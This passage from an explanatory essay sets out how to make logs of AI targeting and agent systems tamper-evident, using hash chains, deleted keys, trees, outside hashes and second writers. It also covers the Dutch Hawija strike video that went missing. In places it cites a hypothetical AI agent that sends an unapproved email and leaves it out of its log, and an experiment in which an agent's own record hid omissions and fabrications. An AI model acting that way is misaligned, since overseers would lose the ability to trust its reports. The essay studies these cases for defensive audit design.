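A log can be unaltered, complete or in order without having the other two properties. *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) borrows a similar distinction from financial auditing, where auditors check separately whether recorded events happened and whether the books include every event.

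### A chain of three entries

In a hash chain, the software computes each entry's hash from its content and the hash of the entry before it:

*hash of entry n = H(content of entry n, hash of entry n − 1)*

where *H* is the hash function. The chain for the invented strike might look like this, with each hash shortened to four characters.

| Entry | Content | Previous hash | This entry's hash |
|---|---|---|---|
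| 1 | 14:02, software recommends Building 14 | 0000 | 7c1e |
| 2 | 14:06, officer approves under Order 31; estimate 3 casualties | 7c1e | a93b |
| 3 | 14:11, drone fires | a93b | 04df |

Order 31 allowed the officer to approve strikes estimated to cause up to ten casualties. Suppose somebody later changes the estimate in entry 2 from 3 to 15, so the officer appears to have exceeded that limit. The altered entry no longer produces the hash a93b, which entry 3 still contains, so the investigator can see that something has changed. Deleting entry 2 or swapping entries 2 and 3 also breaks the chain.

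However, anyone who controls the computer can change entry 2, compute its new hash, copy that into entry 3 and recompute entry 3's hash. This takes a fraction of a second and produces a valid chain. According to *BioFirewall* (2026), which describes security software for AI tools that design genomes, a chain exposes accidental damage and tampering by people with limited access, but not a rewrite by someone with full control. To detect a rewrite, the investigator needs the original final hash, 04df, from somewhere the person rewriting the chain could not reach.

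### Keys that the machine deletes

In *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines* (1998), Schneier and Kelsey describe a scheme that protects earlier log entries even after an attacker seizes the machine. They designed it for computers that can contact a safe machine only occasionally. Jamming rules out the simpler method they mention, which is to send each entry to the safe machine over a constant, reliable link as it is written.

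The scheme works as follows:

1. Before the operation, the vehicle and headquarters agree on a secret starting key.
2. For each entry, the software uses the current key to compute an authentication code, a short value that nobody can produce without the key. The code covers the entry's hash, and therefore everything before it in the chain.
3. The software computes the next key from the current one: *key n + 1 = H(key n)*.
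4. It permanently deletes the current key.

Computing the next key is easy, but nobody has a practical way to compute the previous one. If enemy soldiers seized the vehicle just after entry 3, they would find only key 4. They could not recover key 2 and so could not produce a valid code for a changed casualty estimate. Headquarters still has the starting key, so it can compute every later key and check each entry.

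The software also encrypts each entry with a separate key derived from the current key. A captor cannot read the earlier entries, and headquarters can let an investigator read some of them without revealing the rest. Setup can also work without a data link. A courier can carry the starting messages on a disk or, with some changes to the scheme, staff can read about 22 digits over a voice line.

The scheme cannot protect anything written after the capture, because the captor has the current key and can add entries that pass every check. Schneier and Kelsey warn that a careful attacker might log a fake break-in hours after the real one, so that investigators trust entries the attacker wrote. The protection also fails if the computer keeps a backup of old keys it appears to have deleted.

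Headquarters knows the starting key, so it could forge the whole log, which matters if the investigation covers its own conduct. An outside custodian could hold the starting key instead, or the software could use digital signatures, which anyone can check with a public key but only the holder of a private key can create. Ma and Tsudik's *A New Approach to Secure Logging* describes a version that uses digital signatures and still deletes old keys.

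### Cutting off the end of the log

Ma and Tsudik also show that an attacker can cut entries off the end of a log protected by Schneier and Kelsey's scheme. If someone removes entries 2 and 3, entry 1 still has a valid hash and code, so the investigator sees what looks like a genuine log that ends after the recommendation.

Schneier and Kelsey's software writes a special final entry when it closes a log, so a log without one is suspicious. But a destroyed vehicle never closes its log, so investigators would expect that log to stop abruptly and would find it harder to notice if someone had deleted the last entries.

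The remedy is to keep the number of entries and the latest hash somewhere else. At 14:11 the vehicle could send the drone and its neighbours the message "3 entries, latest hash 04df". With a full 32-byte hash and a four-byte count, the message would take about an eighth of a second to send at 2,400 bits per second. If someone later produced a log with one entry, the investigator would know that two were missing, but not what they contained. *Lightweight Tamper-Evident Log Integrity Verification for IoT Edge Environments* (2026) recommends a similar check for small devices that work far from a data centre.

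The software could also write an entry every minute, even when nothing happens. If the last entry was at 14:02 but other units heard the vehicle on the radio until 14:25, about 23 entries would be missing. A 100-byte entry each minute adds only 144 kilobytes a day, though Ma and Tsudik object that logging at a fixed rate uses computing power and storage inefficiently.

This weakness has affected widely used software. Many Linux systems keep their logs with journald, a program that can seal them with keys that change over time. According to SUSE, a Linux company, an attacker could cut a sealed log short in one version of journald and resume sealing without the integrity check reporting an error. SUSE rated the flaw as low severity and lists it as resolved. The developers reportedly denied that it was a vulnerability. Dörre and Ottenhues later analysed journald's sealing, and its developers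 adopted their patches. An army should therefore test its logging software by attacking it, even if the published scheme is sound.

Ma and Tsudik's own remedy is to keep a single tag for the whole log. After each entry, the software combines that entry's code with the tag and erases the code. To cut off the last two entries, an attacker would need the tag from before they were added, which is no longer on the machine. However, a failed check doesn't show the reviewer which entry is wrong. Nitro, a faster logging system described in *Rethinking Tamper-Evident Logging* (2025), also combines its tags to prevent attackers from cutting off the latest entries. But anyone who had copied the whole machine earlier could put back the old log with its old tag, so a count held elsewhere is still useful.

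Reviewers also need to check the code on every entry. In Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, a reviewer can confirm a log from its last code alone. Ma and Tsudik point out that an attacker with the current key can change earlier entries, rebuild the chain and put a valid code on a new final entry. The codes on the changed entries would no longer match, but a reviewer who checked only the last code would not notice the change.

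### Leaving hashes with other units

Schneier and Kelsey suggested that machines in the field protect one another's logs. Each machine sends its latest hash to another, which records it in its log and sends back a hash of its own. Someone trying to rewrite the command vehicle's log without detection would also have to rewrite the logs of every machine that had received one of its hashes.

In *Agent Flight Recorder*, Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner (2026) tested how much each type of protection adds. Their recorder logs the actions of AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. They tampered at ten positions in a simulated log of 10,000 events.

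| Type of tampering | Hash chain alone | Chain, tree and outside hashes |
|---|---|---|
| Editing an event | 9 of 10 detected | 10 of 10 |
| Deleting an event | 9 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Swapping events | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Writing a second version of the log | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Changes to the final event went undetected because no later entry contained its hash. The chain also did not reveal whether a second version of the log existed, since each version was internally valid. Someone could show one version to a military prosecutor and the other to a court, and neither would see anything wrong unless they compared hashes.

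The recorder adds about 48 millionths of a second per event, so speed is no reason to leave it out of targeting software. It sends its hashes to a public blockchain, a shared ledger that no single organisation controls. While the recorder cannot reach the ledger, the agent continues to act, and the number of records that someone could rewrite grows.

In the invented strike, that period lasted from 13:50 to 14:40. The drone and the neighbouring vehicles could hold hashes during it, but their crews served in the same brigade. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) notes that when a log is kept entirely within an organisation, outsiders still have to trust that organisation. The surviving vehicles should therefore send their hashes to headquarters and to an outside custodian when the link returns. Anyone rewriting the records would then have to finish within those 50 minutes and change the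 hashes on every machine that held them.

A public ledger is most useful when the two sides of a dispute trust no one in common. But the timing of new hashes could reveal when an army's units were busy. Bindschaedler and colleagues accept that a custodian agreed in advance may be cheaper and simpler.

### Logs arranged as a tree

To check one entry against the final hash of a chain, an investigator has to follow every link between them. A tree shortens this. transparency.dev's *Verifiable data structures* explains the method with four records. Suppose the brigade's log has a fourth entry, a damage assessment at 14:15. The software computes a hash for each entry and then combines the hashes in pairs:

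*A = H(hash 1, hash 2)*

*B = H(hash 3, hash 4)*

*top hash = H(A, B)*

The force can show that the approval (entry 2) belongs to this log while keeping the other three entries secret. It needs to provide only the approval, hash 1 and *B*. The investigator computes hash 2, then *A*, then the top hash, and compares it with the custodian's copy.

Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof. For a log of 1,000 entries, the proof needs ten hashes, or 320 bytes, which would take about one second to send over the brigade's slow link. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach calculated that a hash chain might need 800 megabytes to prove that one event belonged to a log of 80 million, while their tree needed three kilobytes.

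A tree can also prove that a later log extends an earlier one. Suppose the vehicle gave the drone the top hash, *A*, at 14:06, when the log had only two entries. Whoever later produces the four-entry log also supplies *B*, and the investigator combines the drone's *A* with *B*. If the result matches the new top hash, the first two entries are the same in both versions. If someone had changed the casualty estimate after 14:06, the new log would have a different *A* and the check would fail.

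Public logs of website certificates, the files browsers use to check that a site is genuine, already work this way. Under the IETF's *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (2021), a log's operator must be able to prove that the log contains everything in any earlier version. But a proof only helps if someone requests it. Crosby and Wallach assume that at least one honest auditor regularly compares versions, and the operator must not know which entries will go unchecked. Public certificate logs have many observers, but an army's logs would be secret, so it would have to appoint someone to check them.

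### Events that never entered the log

None of these methods can show that the software recorded everything. Zhao proves this with two hypothetical histories of an AI agent that sends emails. In one, the agent sends only approved emails and logs them all. In the other, it also sends an unapproved email and does not log it. The two logs are identical, with the same valid signatures and hashes, so nobody who reads only the log can tell which history happened.

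A brigade's log would likewise look the same whether the brigade fired once with approval or also fired a second time without recording it.

Ma and Tsudik's attack shows that recomputing a hash chain can confirm that nobody has shortened the log only if somebody else holds the latest hash or count. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) usefully puts human approvals in the same log as technical events, but it overlooks this condition when it claims that recomputing the chain can detect shortening.

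The best remedy is a second record, kept by a machine that the first machine does not control. Zhao gives an invented example in which an agent's signed log lists three emails and passes every check, but the company's mail gateway recorded four. The gateway's record reveals the fourth email but doesn't prove that the agent sent it, because people may have used the same account.

An experiment that Zhao cites supports this approach. Researchers introduced 28 omissions and fabrications into logs kept by the software that ran an AI agent. A log kept outside that software exposed all 28, while the hash chain exposed none because the software had built it from the falsified record. *Hearsay* (2026) reports that in all 16 agent frameworks it examined, the software running the agent was the only writer of the record. These were civilian systems, and the public does not know whether Maven has a second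 writer.

In the invented strike, the drone could be the second writer. It would log each order it received and each missile it released, and an investigator would compare the two logs. A release with no matching approval points to a missing record or an unauthorised attack, while an approval with no matching release may mean that the order never arrived.

*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) describes software that approves an AI agent's action only after safely storing the record of its decision. A drone could similarly require each order to contain the hash of the stored approval. In an emergency, the drone should still accept an order without a hash and log that the hash was missing.

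### Clocks that drift and clocks that someone sets wrongly

An ordinary quartz clock might gain or lose 20 millionths of a second every second, or 20 parts per million. Without correction, its error would grow as follows:

*50 minutes: 3,000 seconds × 0.00002 = 0.06 seconds*

*30 days: 2,592,000 seconds × 0.00002 ≈ 52 seconds*

Clock drift during the 50-minute jam is therefore too small to matter, but after a month it can affect an investigation. Two clocks drifting in opposite directions could by then disagree by 104 seconds, more than the one-minute difference between the accounts of how the Kunduz hospital attack ended. Investigators need to know when staff last corrected each clock and what time source they used.

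A wrongly set clock can cause much larger errors. Many machines set their clocks by signals from navigation satellites. If an enemy jams those signals, the clock keeps running and drifts slowly. But if an enemy transmits imitation signals that carry a false time, the machine may set its clock to that time.

Suppose that, before the strike, a false signal had set the vehicle's clock back by 20 minutes. The log would put the approval at 13:46, four minutes before headquarters recorded the loss of contact. Order 31 applied only after ten minutes without contact, so the officer would appear to have acted without authority. The hash chain would still be valid because nobody had changed an entry.

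The log should record every clock adjustment, with its size and source. It should also include a count of seconds since the computer started, which satellite signals don't affect. The software can then recognise corrections too large to be due to drift, such as a 20-minute correction to a clock that was right an hour ago. Such a clock should be wrong by no more than about 0.07 seconds.

People make similar mistakes when they convert times. Afghanistan is four and a half hours ahead of Coordinated Universal Time, so an analyst who rounds to a whole hour would misplace every event by 30 minutes. Each entry should state its time zone.

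### Finding the order without trusting the clocks

Software on a single machine can number its entries, which preserves their order even if somebody resets the clock. The numbers show the order in which the software recorded events, which may differ from the order in which they happened. If two officers press buttons at almost the same moment, the software has to put one first. Bindschaedler and colleagues mark such events as simultaneous so that readers do not assume one led to the other.

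Messages connect the logs of two machines, because a message cannot arrive before it is sent. Suppose the vehicle and the drone logged these times.

| Event | Vehicle's clock | Drone's clock |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicle sends the order to fire | 14:10:30 | |
| Drone receives the order | | 14:07:55 |
| Drone fires | | 14:08:25 |
| Drone reports that it has fired | | 14:08:27 |
| Vehicle receives the report | 14:11:05 | |

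The drone's clock must be at least 2 minutes 35 seconds behind the vehicle's, because the order cannot have arrived before 14:10:30 on the vehicle's clock. The difference is at most 2 minutes 38 seconds, because the report cannot have arrived before the drone sent it. The drone therefore fired between 14:11:00 and 14:11:03 on the vehicle's clock. Without this correction, it would appear to have fired two minutes before the order.

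This calculation assumes that nobody reset either clock during the exchange. It also relates the two clocks only to each other, and both could be wrong. To compare them with outside clocks, an investigator can use an event that several devices recorded, such as the explosion, which might appear in the drone's video and on a resident's phone. If the phone recorded only the sound from a kilometre away, the investigator should subtract about three seconds for the sound to travel.

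A hash can prove which record came first without a clock. If the order to fire contains the approval's hash, a93b, the approval must have existed before the vehicle sent that order, because nobody could have known the hash before the software wrote the entry. When machines exchange hashes under Schneier and Kelsey's scheme, they also compare times and log an error if these differ too much. Regular exchanges would have exposed the drone's slow clock before the strike.

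Order alone does not establish cause, as Ojewale and colleagues point out. A warning may have come before the approval without affecting it.

### A sealed record of each engagement

States may accept these checks more readily if they don't have to publish their records. In *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*, written for the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, a campaign group, the physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) proposed a way to check records without publishing them under a future treaty banning autonomous weapons. They argued that an inspector could hardly prove that a weapon had no hidden autonomous mode, since a software update might add one. They recommended that the treaty instead let inspectors check afterwards that a person had ordered a particular attack.

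Their proposal works in five steps:

1. The operator's console records the moments up to and including the command to attack. The record includes what the operator saw, a video of the operator's hands on the controls, the commands, and codes identifying the operator and the responsible commander.
2. The state keeps this record secret. A "glass box", a device whose hardware and software are open to inspection, stores a hash of the record and the time of the command.
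3. A second glass box on the weapon records when it fires and a hash of the weapon's own data. The console also sends it the first hash and time.
4. Inspectors from a treaty organisation periodically collect the hashes and check that the boxes work.
5. If somebody challenges an attack, the state shows the inspectors the relevant record, and they check it against the hash.

The second box would be particularly valuable in the invented strike. The attack at 14:25 would have destroyed the box in the command vehicle, but the drone would have carried away a copy of that box's hash. If the drone were one-way, it would have destroyed its own box, so a nearby vehicle would need to hold a copy too.

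Gubrud and Altmann require the time on the console to be earlier than the time on the weapon. With the slow drone clock described above, an honest brigade would fail that test. The console should send the hash with the order itself, so that the sequence doesn't depend on two clocks. (The original proposal sends it immediately after the engagement.)

A stolen collection of hashes would reveal how often a force attacked and when, because the times are stored with the hashes. The hashes themselves would be only "strings of gibberish", as the physicists say, but short records need extra protection. If a record contained only a building number and "yes" or "no", someone could compute the hash of every possibility and find the one that matched. The software can prevent this by adding a long random number to each record before it computes the hash.

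The state could still refuse to produce the record or claim to have lost it, but the hash would prove that a record had existed, which makes a refusal harder to explain. In *Can an autonomous weapons ban be verified?*, Gubrud and Altmann argue that these measures, together with inspections and ordinary intelligence, would make cheating too risky to be worthwhile. That may be too optimistic about a state fighting for its survival. The method is easier to defend as a way for a state to answer a false accusation, because the state can disclose one record without disclosing the others.

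The proposal concerns whether a person gave the command. A review of decision-support software also needs the recommendation and the estimate, but a force could seal those records in the same way.

### A sealed entry can still be false

Cryptography protects a false entry just as well as a true one. In an email that Travis H. quoted in *Interesting bit of a quote* (2006), Kelsey wrote that logs of the kind he invented "only work if the logging machine is honest when the logs are written".

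A hash chain would have perfectly preserved the German colonel's false "troops in contact" and the military label on the school at Minab. A seal might even have made these errors more persuasive, since a reviewer who hears that a record is "cryptographically verified" may take that to mean that it is correct. Someone can also edit a video before computing its hash. (The next section covers the edited video in the Hawija case.)

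A valid seal doesn't prove what happened, but it is still useful because many false accounts take shape after the event, when people learn what they need to explain. If an officer's written reason was "no people visible since 13:55" and the software sealed it at 14:06, the officer cannot soften it after reports of civilian deaths arrive. The seal also protects an honest officer accused of rewriting the record.

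An investigator needs evidence from a source that the entry's author did not control to detect an entry that was false from the start, such as the aircraft's video in the German case or the radar tapes from the Vincennes. A force with a limited budget should therefore install a basic hash chain, leave copies of its hashes with other units, and fund independent recordings before more elaborate cryptography.

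## Storing, finding and handing over the records

A record can survive undamaged and still never reach the investigator who needs it. After a Dutch air strike on the Iraqi town of Hawija in 2015, the Dutch defence ministry told an official inquiry that an important video no longer existed, and the inquiry published its report without it. Two months later the ministry found the video in an air-base archive, where it had been throughout the inquiry.

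### The strike and the commander's report

On the night of 2 June 2015, two Dutch F-16s in the American-led coalition bombed a site in Hawija where ISIS built car bombs. The bombs set off a large store of explosives. At least 70 civilians died, although the pre-strike estimate was zero civilian deaths.

The government-appointed Commissie van Onderzoek Wapeninzet Hawija (2026), or Sorgdrager commission, found that intelligence services had missed how much explosive the factory held. People, including refugees, also lived in the surrounding industrial zone. The pilots' target pack mentioned home-made explosives at the factory but not the nearby residential districts. The American estimation method leaves out secondary explosions, so the mention of explosives was in effect a written warning that the estimate might be too low. A reviewer needs both the estimate and the pack, because the estimate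 alone makes the deaths look impossible to foresee.

The commander of the Dutch unit in Jordan watched the F-16s' video, immediately thought the explosion might have killed civilians, and told his contacts in The Hague. But his after-action report recorded only "multiple industrial buildings destroyed by secondary explosions" and did not mention possible civilian deaths. He later told the commission that he had no visible evidence of them.

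Dutch prosecutors rely on this report when they decide whether to investigate a strike. Since the European court's judgment on the death of Azhar Sabah Jaloud, commanders have had to include in it any suspicion of civilian casualties. Commissie Brouwer's *Onderzoeksrapport naar de teruggevonden F-16 videobeelden Hawija (Irak)* (2026), the report of a second inquiry, which traced the missing video, gives the dates for the Hawija case. Prosecutors received the commander's report on 29 June 2015 and saw no reason to investigate. They opened an investigation only after the ministry sent them two American reports in February 2016, and they eventually decided not to prosecute anyone.

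A better form would ask separately whether the commander suspects civilian deaths and what evidence exists so far. The defence minister at the time, Brekelmans (2025), told parliament in *Beantwoording Feitelijke vragen over de F-16 videobeelden Hawija en missie-archivering* that the ministry was revising its rules to clarify how commanders should report a suspicion.

### How a saved video became "overwritten"

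An F-16 records its cockpit displays on a removable drive. After a strike, the unit copied a few minutes of video from around the moment of impact and put the drive back into an aircraft, and the next flight recorded over the rest.

On the morning after the Hawija strike, the unit asked the pilots of two F-16s returning from another mission to fly over the town. One aircraft filmed the damage, and somebody saved four minutes and 25 seconds of the recording. The unit's filing rules covered only video of strikes, so this person filed the 3 June video under 2 June, in the folder for the previous night's attack. From February 2022, the commission was also asking for a video from the wrong date, 4 June.

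In November 2022 the ministry replied that "these images do not exist", explaining that staff had judged the video not worth keeping and that new data had overwritten it the next day. The official who supplied this answer, an experienced F-16 pilot, knew what normally happened to video that nobody copied and had never come across this one, so he concluded that it was gone. That was a reasonable guess, but the ministry presented it as a fact. If the reply had listed where staff had searched, the commission could have seen that nobody had asked the air bases.

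According to the Brouwer commission, the video came close to the inquiry several times.

| Date | What happened | Why the inquiry did not receive the video |
|---|---|---|
| June 2021 | The commission visited Volkel air base, where the whole folder was available in the briefing room | Its hosts gave it an edited compilation |
| October 2021 | A ministry list marked the video as "present (classified)" | Nobody sent it |
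| June–July 2022 | The official asked Leeuwarden air base for its Hawija data, except the weapon video he already had | Staff probably took this to exclude the entire video folder |
| Spring 2023 | Somebody compiling a list of Dutch strikes came across the video | That person did not know the commission wanted it |
| February 2024 | The official's successor gained remote access to the folder | He did not know anyone was looking for the video |
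| September–November 2024 | An archiving team made the video searchable and gave it to the central archive | Nobody told the commission |

The commission already had part of the missing video. The day after the strike, somebody had edited a compilation of two minutes and 17 seconds, which included 26 seconds from the morning flight. The ministry gave copies to prosecutors and the commission, and used it to brief four defence ministers. None of them recognised the morning pictures, despite clues such as jumps in the on-screen clock and the letters "TV", which marked a camera mode that pilots used mainly by day. The official who thought the video was gone had also worked with the compilation.

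The ministry found the full video on 26 March 2025, two days after the newspaper de Volkskrant published an article about its disappearance.

### Concealment or disorder

The Brouwer commission examined the ministry's data systems and spoke to about 30 people. It found no sign that anyone had deliberately withheld the video. It blamed the episode on misunderstandings, staff changes, confusing terms and poor archiving.

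The Sorgdrager commission was much harsher. It complained that the ministry had repeatedly sent it from one place to another and withheld important original images. The ministry first said the wider mission archive was in its central store, but the archivists there had never received it. The ministry then said the archive was at a military history institute, whose director said it had never been there. The commission later received a USB stick that contained only strings of digits. Four months after that, it received a DVD with fire instructions and order forms, but no video of the strike. According to Ministerie van Defensie's *Bestrijding internationaal terrorisme* (2026), a letter to parliament, the commission concluded that the ministry's conduct had unacceptably hindered democratic oversight.

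Both commissions can be right, because disorder can obstruct an inquiry without anyone intending it. The emails and file data support the finding of no deliberate concealment well, but some questions remain. For instance, a leftover system file shows that someone at Volkel opened the video's subfolder on 9 March 2023, while the commission was still working. Investigators could not find out who it was or why, though they probably could have with a log of who opened each file.

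The commissions also disagree about who saw the video in 2015. Two people told the Sorgdrager commission that in The Hague they had seen footage from the morning flight, though one was only almost certain. The Brouwer commission concluded that the full video could not have been there, and that officials had most likely seen a short clip containing seven seconds of it. The file data favour the Brouwer commission's conclusion but are incomplete, because some of the ministry's systems did not log traffic in 2015 and some deleted accounts 20 days after the user left.

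The interview records might have helped settle the question, but the Sorgdrager commission had destroyed them four weeks after publication, as its rules required. That was about a month before the ministry found the video. When the commission reopened its inquiry, it had to work from its own thematic summary of the interviews. Nobody can now check whether a witness described the full video or only a clip.

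The commission had a reason for its rule, because promising confidentiality can encourage witnesses to speak. But survivors and relatives of the dead were still suing the Dutch state, so it would have been safer to seal the records with an independent custodian until the case ended.

How much the video would have changed is also disputed. The Sorgdrager commission considered it a crucial source because it clearly showed destruction in the residential districts as well as the industrial zone. Many defence staff pointed out that an American drone had taken better pictures. But the American damage assessment reached The Hague on 5 June, after the commander had written his report. The video is therefore better evidence than the American material of what he could have known when he left his suspicion out of the report.

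### Stopping deletion after a report of harm

A hold is an order to stop deleting or reusing records that an investigation may need, and it has to take effect quickly. The Hawija pilots told the commission that they had stayed over the target for 20 minutes to see the effects of the strike, but the unit's rules required it to keep only a minute of video on either side of the impact. The full recordings still existed on 4 June, when the unit showed video from the drives to a military police officer who reported to the prosecutors. If somebody had set the drives aside that day, investigators could have watched all 20 minutes.

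Suspected civilian harm should therefore trigger the order automatically, without waiting for confirmation. A large difference between the estimated and actual damage should also trigger it. For the invented strike, the order might read as follows.

> Hold 7 covers the strike on Building 14 at 14:11. Keep all records of this strike, including the drone's memory, radio recordings, chat messages, email accounts, target lists and the software version in use. Do not reuse the drone's memory card. This order also applies to headquarters and the software supplier. Only the inspector general may lift it.

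The brigade's own commander may have an interest in letting the records be lost. An order to preserve them must reach everyone who has a copy. At Hawija, the person who found the video in 2023 would have known it was important if the file had carried a notice that an inquiry was looking for it.

A unit that sets a drive aside needs a spare to keep flying, but the data takes up little space. Two aircraft that each recorded three displays for five hours, at two megabits per second per display, would produce 27 gigabytes. Dutch F-16s used weapons more than 2,100 times during the whole campaign. Storing 27 gigabytes for every use would have taken about 57 terabytes.

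### How long to keep records

A hold cannot save records that the force deleted before anyone reported harm. The Dutch public learned only in 2019 that Dutch aircraft had carried out the Hawija strike. A system that deleted its logs after a year would have lost its logs of the strike by then. A force therefore needs a long retention period for every strike, including those that appear to have gone well.

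The Dutch defence ministry's schedule requires it to keep records of processes that directly affect operations for at least 20 years. Staff must then follow a set procedure to destroy the records and permanently keep a statement of what they destroyed and under which rule. The commission could have tested the "overwritten" claim by asking to see such a statement.

The rules for soldiers are much less clear, according to the Dutch inspectorate for government information and heritage (Inspectie Overheidsinformatie en Erfgoed). Its report *Missiearchivering*, the first from an investigation that followed the video's discovery, examined 49 ministry instructions and concluded that they did not ensure complete or accessible mission archives. Several limited record-keeping to information "worth archiving", but the Dutch archives law makes no such distinction. It covers everything the ministry creates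 or receives in its work, including drafts, chat messages, video and data from weapon systems.

One of those instructions stated that data did not count as records, even when they came from an operation. An officer who followed it could have deleted a targeting program's log while keeping a printed summary. The inspectorate wants the ministry to correct the instructions and reduce their number. Ministerie van Defensie's *Rapport Fase 1* (2026), an internal note from June, advised the minister to accept the findings and make the improvements urgently. In the second phase, inspectors will look at the ministry's information systems and a sample of its older archives.

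Keeping everything for decades is risky because the files may contain the phone data of people who did nothing wrong and could show a thief how the force operates. A force can reduce both risks by encrypting old records and limiting who can open them. It can also keep bulky raw data for less time than decision records, unless a hold applies.

### Originals, edited copies and labels

The Sorgdrager commission eventually received the longer recordings of the attack and could hear the pilots' voices for the first time. The pilots called the explosion "huge" and said that more than a bomb must have gone off. The edited video compilation had no voices and less clear pictures. The commission had found five copies of it in the central archive, but together they provided no more evidence than a single copy would have.

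Staff often have good reasons to edit a video. The Brouwer commission found that the unit in Jordan had made the compilation for coalition headquarters in Qatar and obscured tactical information before sending it. The Sorgdrager commission believes the video was meant to publicize a successful strike, and that the Americans dropped that plan once reports of civilian deaths seemed credible. On either account, the video wasn't made for an investigation. Prosecutors received it without being told that it was a compilation.

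A force should store the original where nobody can change it, and every edited copy should list its sources. The Brouwer commission did not publish a breakdown showing which flight each part of the compilation came from until 2026. The Sorgdrager commission still could not match two fragments, a column of smoke and a night scene, to any original it had received. With a line such as "1:51 to 2:17 from the morning flight", every later viewer would have known what they were watching.

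Labels also help people find a file when they use different words for it. The commission asked for the "second BDA" (battle damage assessment) because ministry documents used that name, but many staff thought only the Americans produced battle damage assessments. In October 2022 an archivist directed the commission to a six-second clip from the missing video, but the commission replied that the clip concerned something else.

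The drone video of the invented strike could carry these labels.

| Label | Invented entry | Problem at Hawija that it addresses |
|---|---|---|
| Strike number | 14-1 | Staff stored the video under the previous day's date |
| Time and place of filming | 14:09 to 14:14, with coordinates | The inquiry asked for the wrong day |
| Description in ordinary words | "Attack on Building 14 and damage afterwards" | People disagreed about what "BDA" meant |
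| Original or edited | Original | Viewers did not know that the compilation mixed two flights |
| Source of an edited copy | None needed | The commission could not trace two fragments |
| Other holders | Neighbouring vehicle, headquarters | The official did not know that the bases had the video |

The software can fill in most of these automatically. Under fire, a soldier should have to add only the strike number, and staff can complete the rest later. Copying files with their original dates intact also helps. The Brouwer commission could trace several clips from Jordan to The Hague because the copies still showed when the clips were first saved.

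### Recording who held the evidence

Chain of custody is the documented history of who held a piece of evidence and what they did to it. ISO/IEC 27037, an international standard first published in 2012, covers how to identify, collect, copy and preserve digital evidence. Under the standard, people should handle the original as little as possible and record who had access to it, when, where and why. If somebody has to change the evidence, for example by switching on a damaged device, the record should include their name and the reason.

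The Berkeley Protocol, from the UN Human Rights Office and the University of California, Berkeley, offers similar guidance for material that investigators find online. If a resident posts a phone video of the strike, an investigator should save the file, its web address and the time of collection, because the post may disappear the next day. The investigator should also compute a hash of the file and do any analysis on a separate working copy.

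For the drone's memory card in the invented strike, the chain might begin like this.

| Time | Person | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 14:58 | Drone crew chief | Removes the card and seals it in bag 31 |
| 16:20 | Brigade evidence officer | Opens the bag, copies the card, records the hash 5e70 and reseals the bag |
| 19:05 | Courier | Signs for the bag |
| 08:30 next day | Headquarters archivist | Checks the seal, finds the same hash and stores the card |

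The evidence officer would copy the card through a write blocker, a device that lets a computer read storage without changing it. The matching hashes show that nobody altered the card's data between 16:20 and 08:30. For the 82 minutes before the first hash, a reviewer can rely only on the seal and the crew chief's account. If the brigade has no write blocker, it should leave the card sealed and let headquarters copy it.

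Dutch practice fell well short of this. In 2023 government auditors looked into a missing report from the Afghanistan mission and found that units had kept original storage devices in safes, some without a backup. There was no central check that the data remained unedited. The Sorgdrager commission says the same was true of the mission against ISIS.

### What the American files contained

The Netherlands had useful video of one strike but could not find it. The United States kept a large collection of files on reported civilian deaths, but many contained little evidence from outside the military. In December 2021 The New York Times published a review of more than 1,300 Pentagon assessments of such reports from Iraq and Syria, which it had obtained through freedom-of-information requests and lawsuits. Investigators visited the site in only one case and interviewed survivors or witnesses in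 only two. None of the files recorded a finding of wrongdoing or disciplinary action.

Assessors who rely on the force's own logs and video can reject a true report if those records are incomplete. Finding no wrongdoing is therefore weak evidence that there was none. Wartime site visits can be dangerous or impossible, but investigators can often reach witnesses by telephone.

A month later the RAND Corporation, a research organisation, published an assessment that Congress had required. RAND concluded that the Pentagon lacked the organisation, training and equipment to meet its responsibilities for civilian harm. In August 2022 the Pentagon adopted an action plan that included standard reporting and better management of data on civilian harm, and its 2023 instruction made many of the plan's measures permanent policy. But later staff cuts have left few people to run such a system or check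 what goes into it. Better records also do not guarantee publication, as the delayed Minab report shows.

### Opening classified records

Dutch officials refused several requests for the Hawija videos without checking which videos they had. In 2018 the country's highest administrative court had allowed the ministry to keep footage of another F-16 strike secret. Staff then treated that ruling as a general rule, and in 2020 they refused requests from journalists and parliament without opening the Hawija folder. They might have found the video five years earlier if they had listed what existed before deciding what to release.

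Investigators can use records that stay secret, as the German investigation of the 2009 Kunduz strike showed. A judge can hear arguments about such records in a closed session, and the victims can receive a summary of what the records show. Redacted images may be enough for a public showing but not for an investigation. After parliament saw a redacted version of the Hawija footage, the Sorgdrager commission insisted on copies with all the technical data visible.

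Victims are usually the last to get access to records. In the Hawija lawsuit, the claimants asked for the damage assessments in 2022. The state refused, arguing that the assessments were irrelevant to the legal question and that releasing them could strain relations with its allies. By February 2026, the court had reportedly still not ruled on the request.

### Records held by an ally

The main American investigation of the Hawija strike ended in August 2015, and an officer added conclusions in September. The Dutch defence ministry tried several times to obtain the report, although its own aircraft had dropped the bombs. It received a classified version in January 2016 without the 24 annexes. The annexes arrived in April 2020, after The New York Times and two Dutch news organisations had used American freedom-of-information law to get them released. Dutch prosecutors had closed their investigation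 more than two years earlier.

An ally may have good reasons to protect its sources, and a small partner cannot force a large one to share. But the partners can agree before an operation which records each will receive, how soon, and whether a hold ordered by one applies to the other. If an allied headquarters had supplied the no-strike list in the invented strike, the brigade should keep its own copy of every version it used, because it may not be able to get one later.

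The inspectorate found a related gap in the Dutch rules, which do not make clear that the minister is responsible for records Dutch personnel create or send during a multinational mission. A Dutch officer at a coalition headquarters could reasonably assume that the coalition would keep them. When the coalition closes that headquarters, each country may discover that it had relied on another to keep the records.

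### Records held by a contractor

A company that runs the targeting software may also store the logs, and only its engineers may know how to read them. It may also have a stake in what an investigation finds. Palantir, for example, has denied that its software was at fault at Minab. Such a company should not hold the only copy of the logs.

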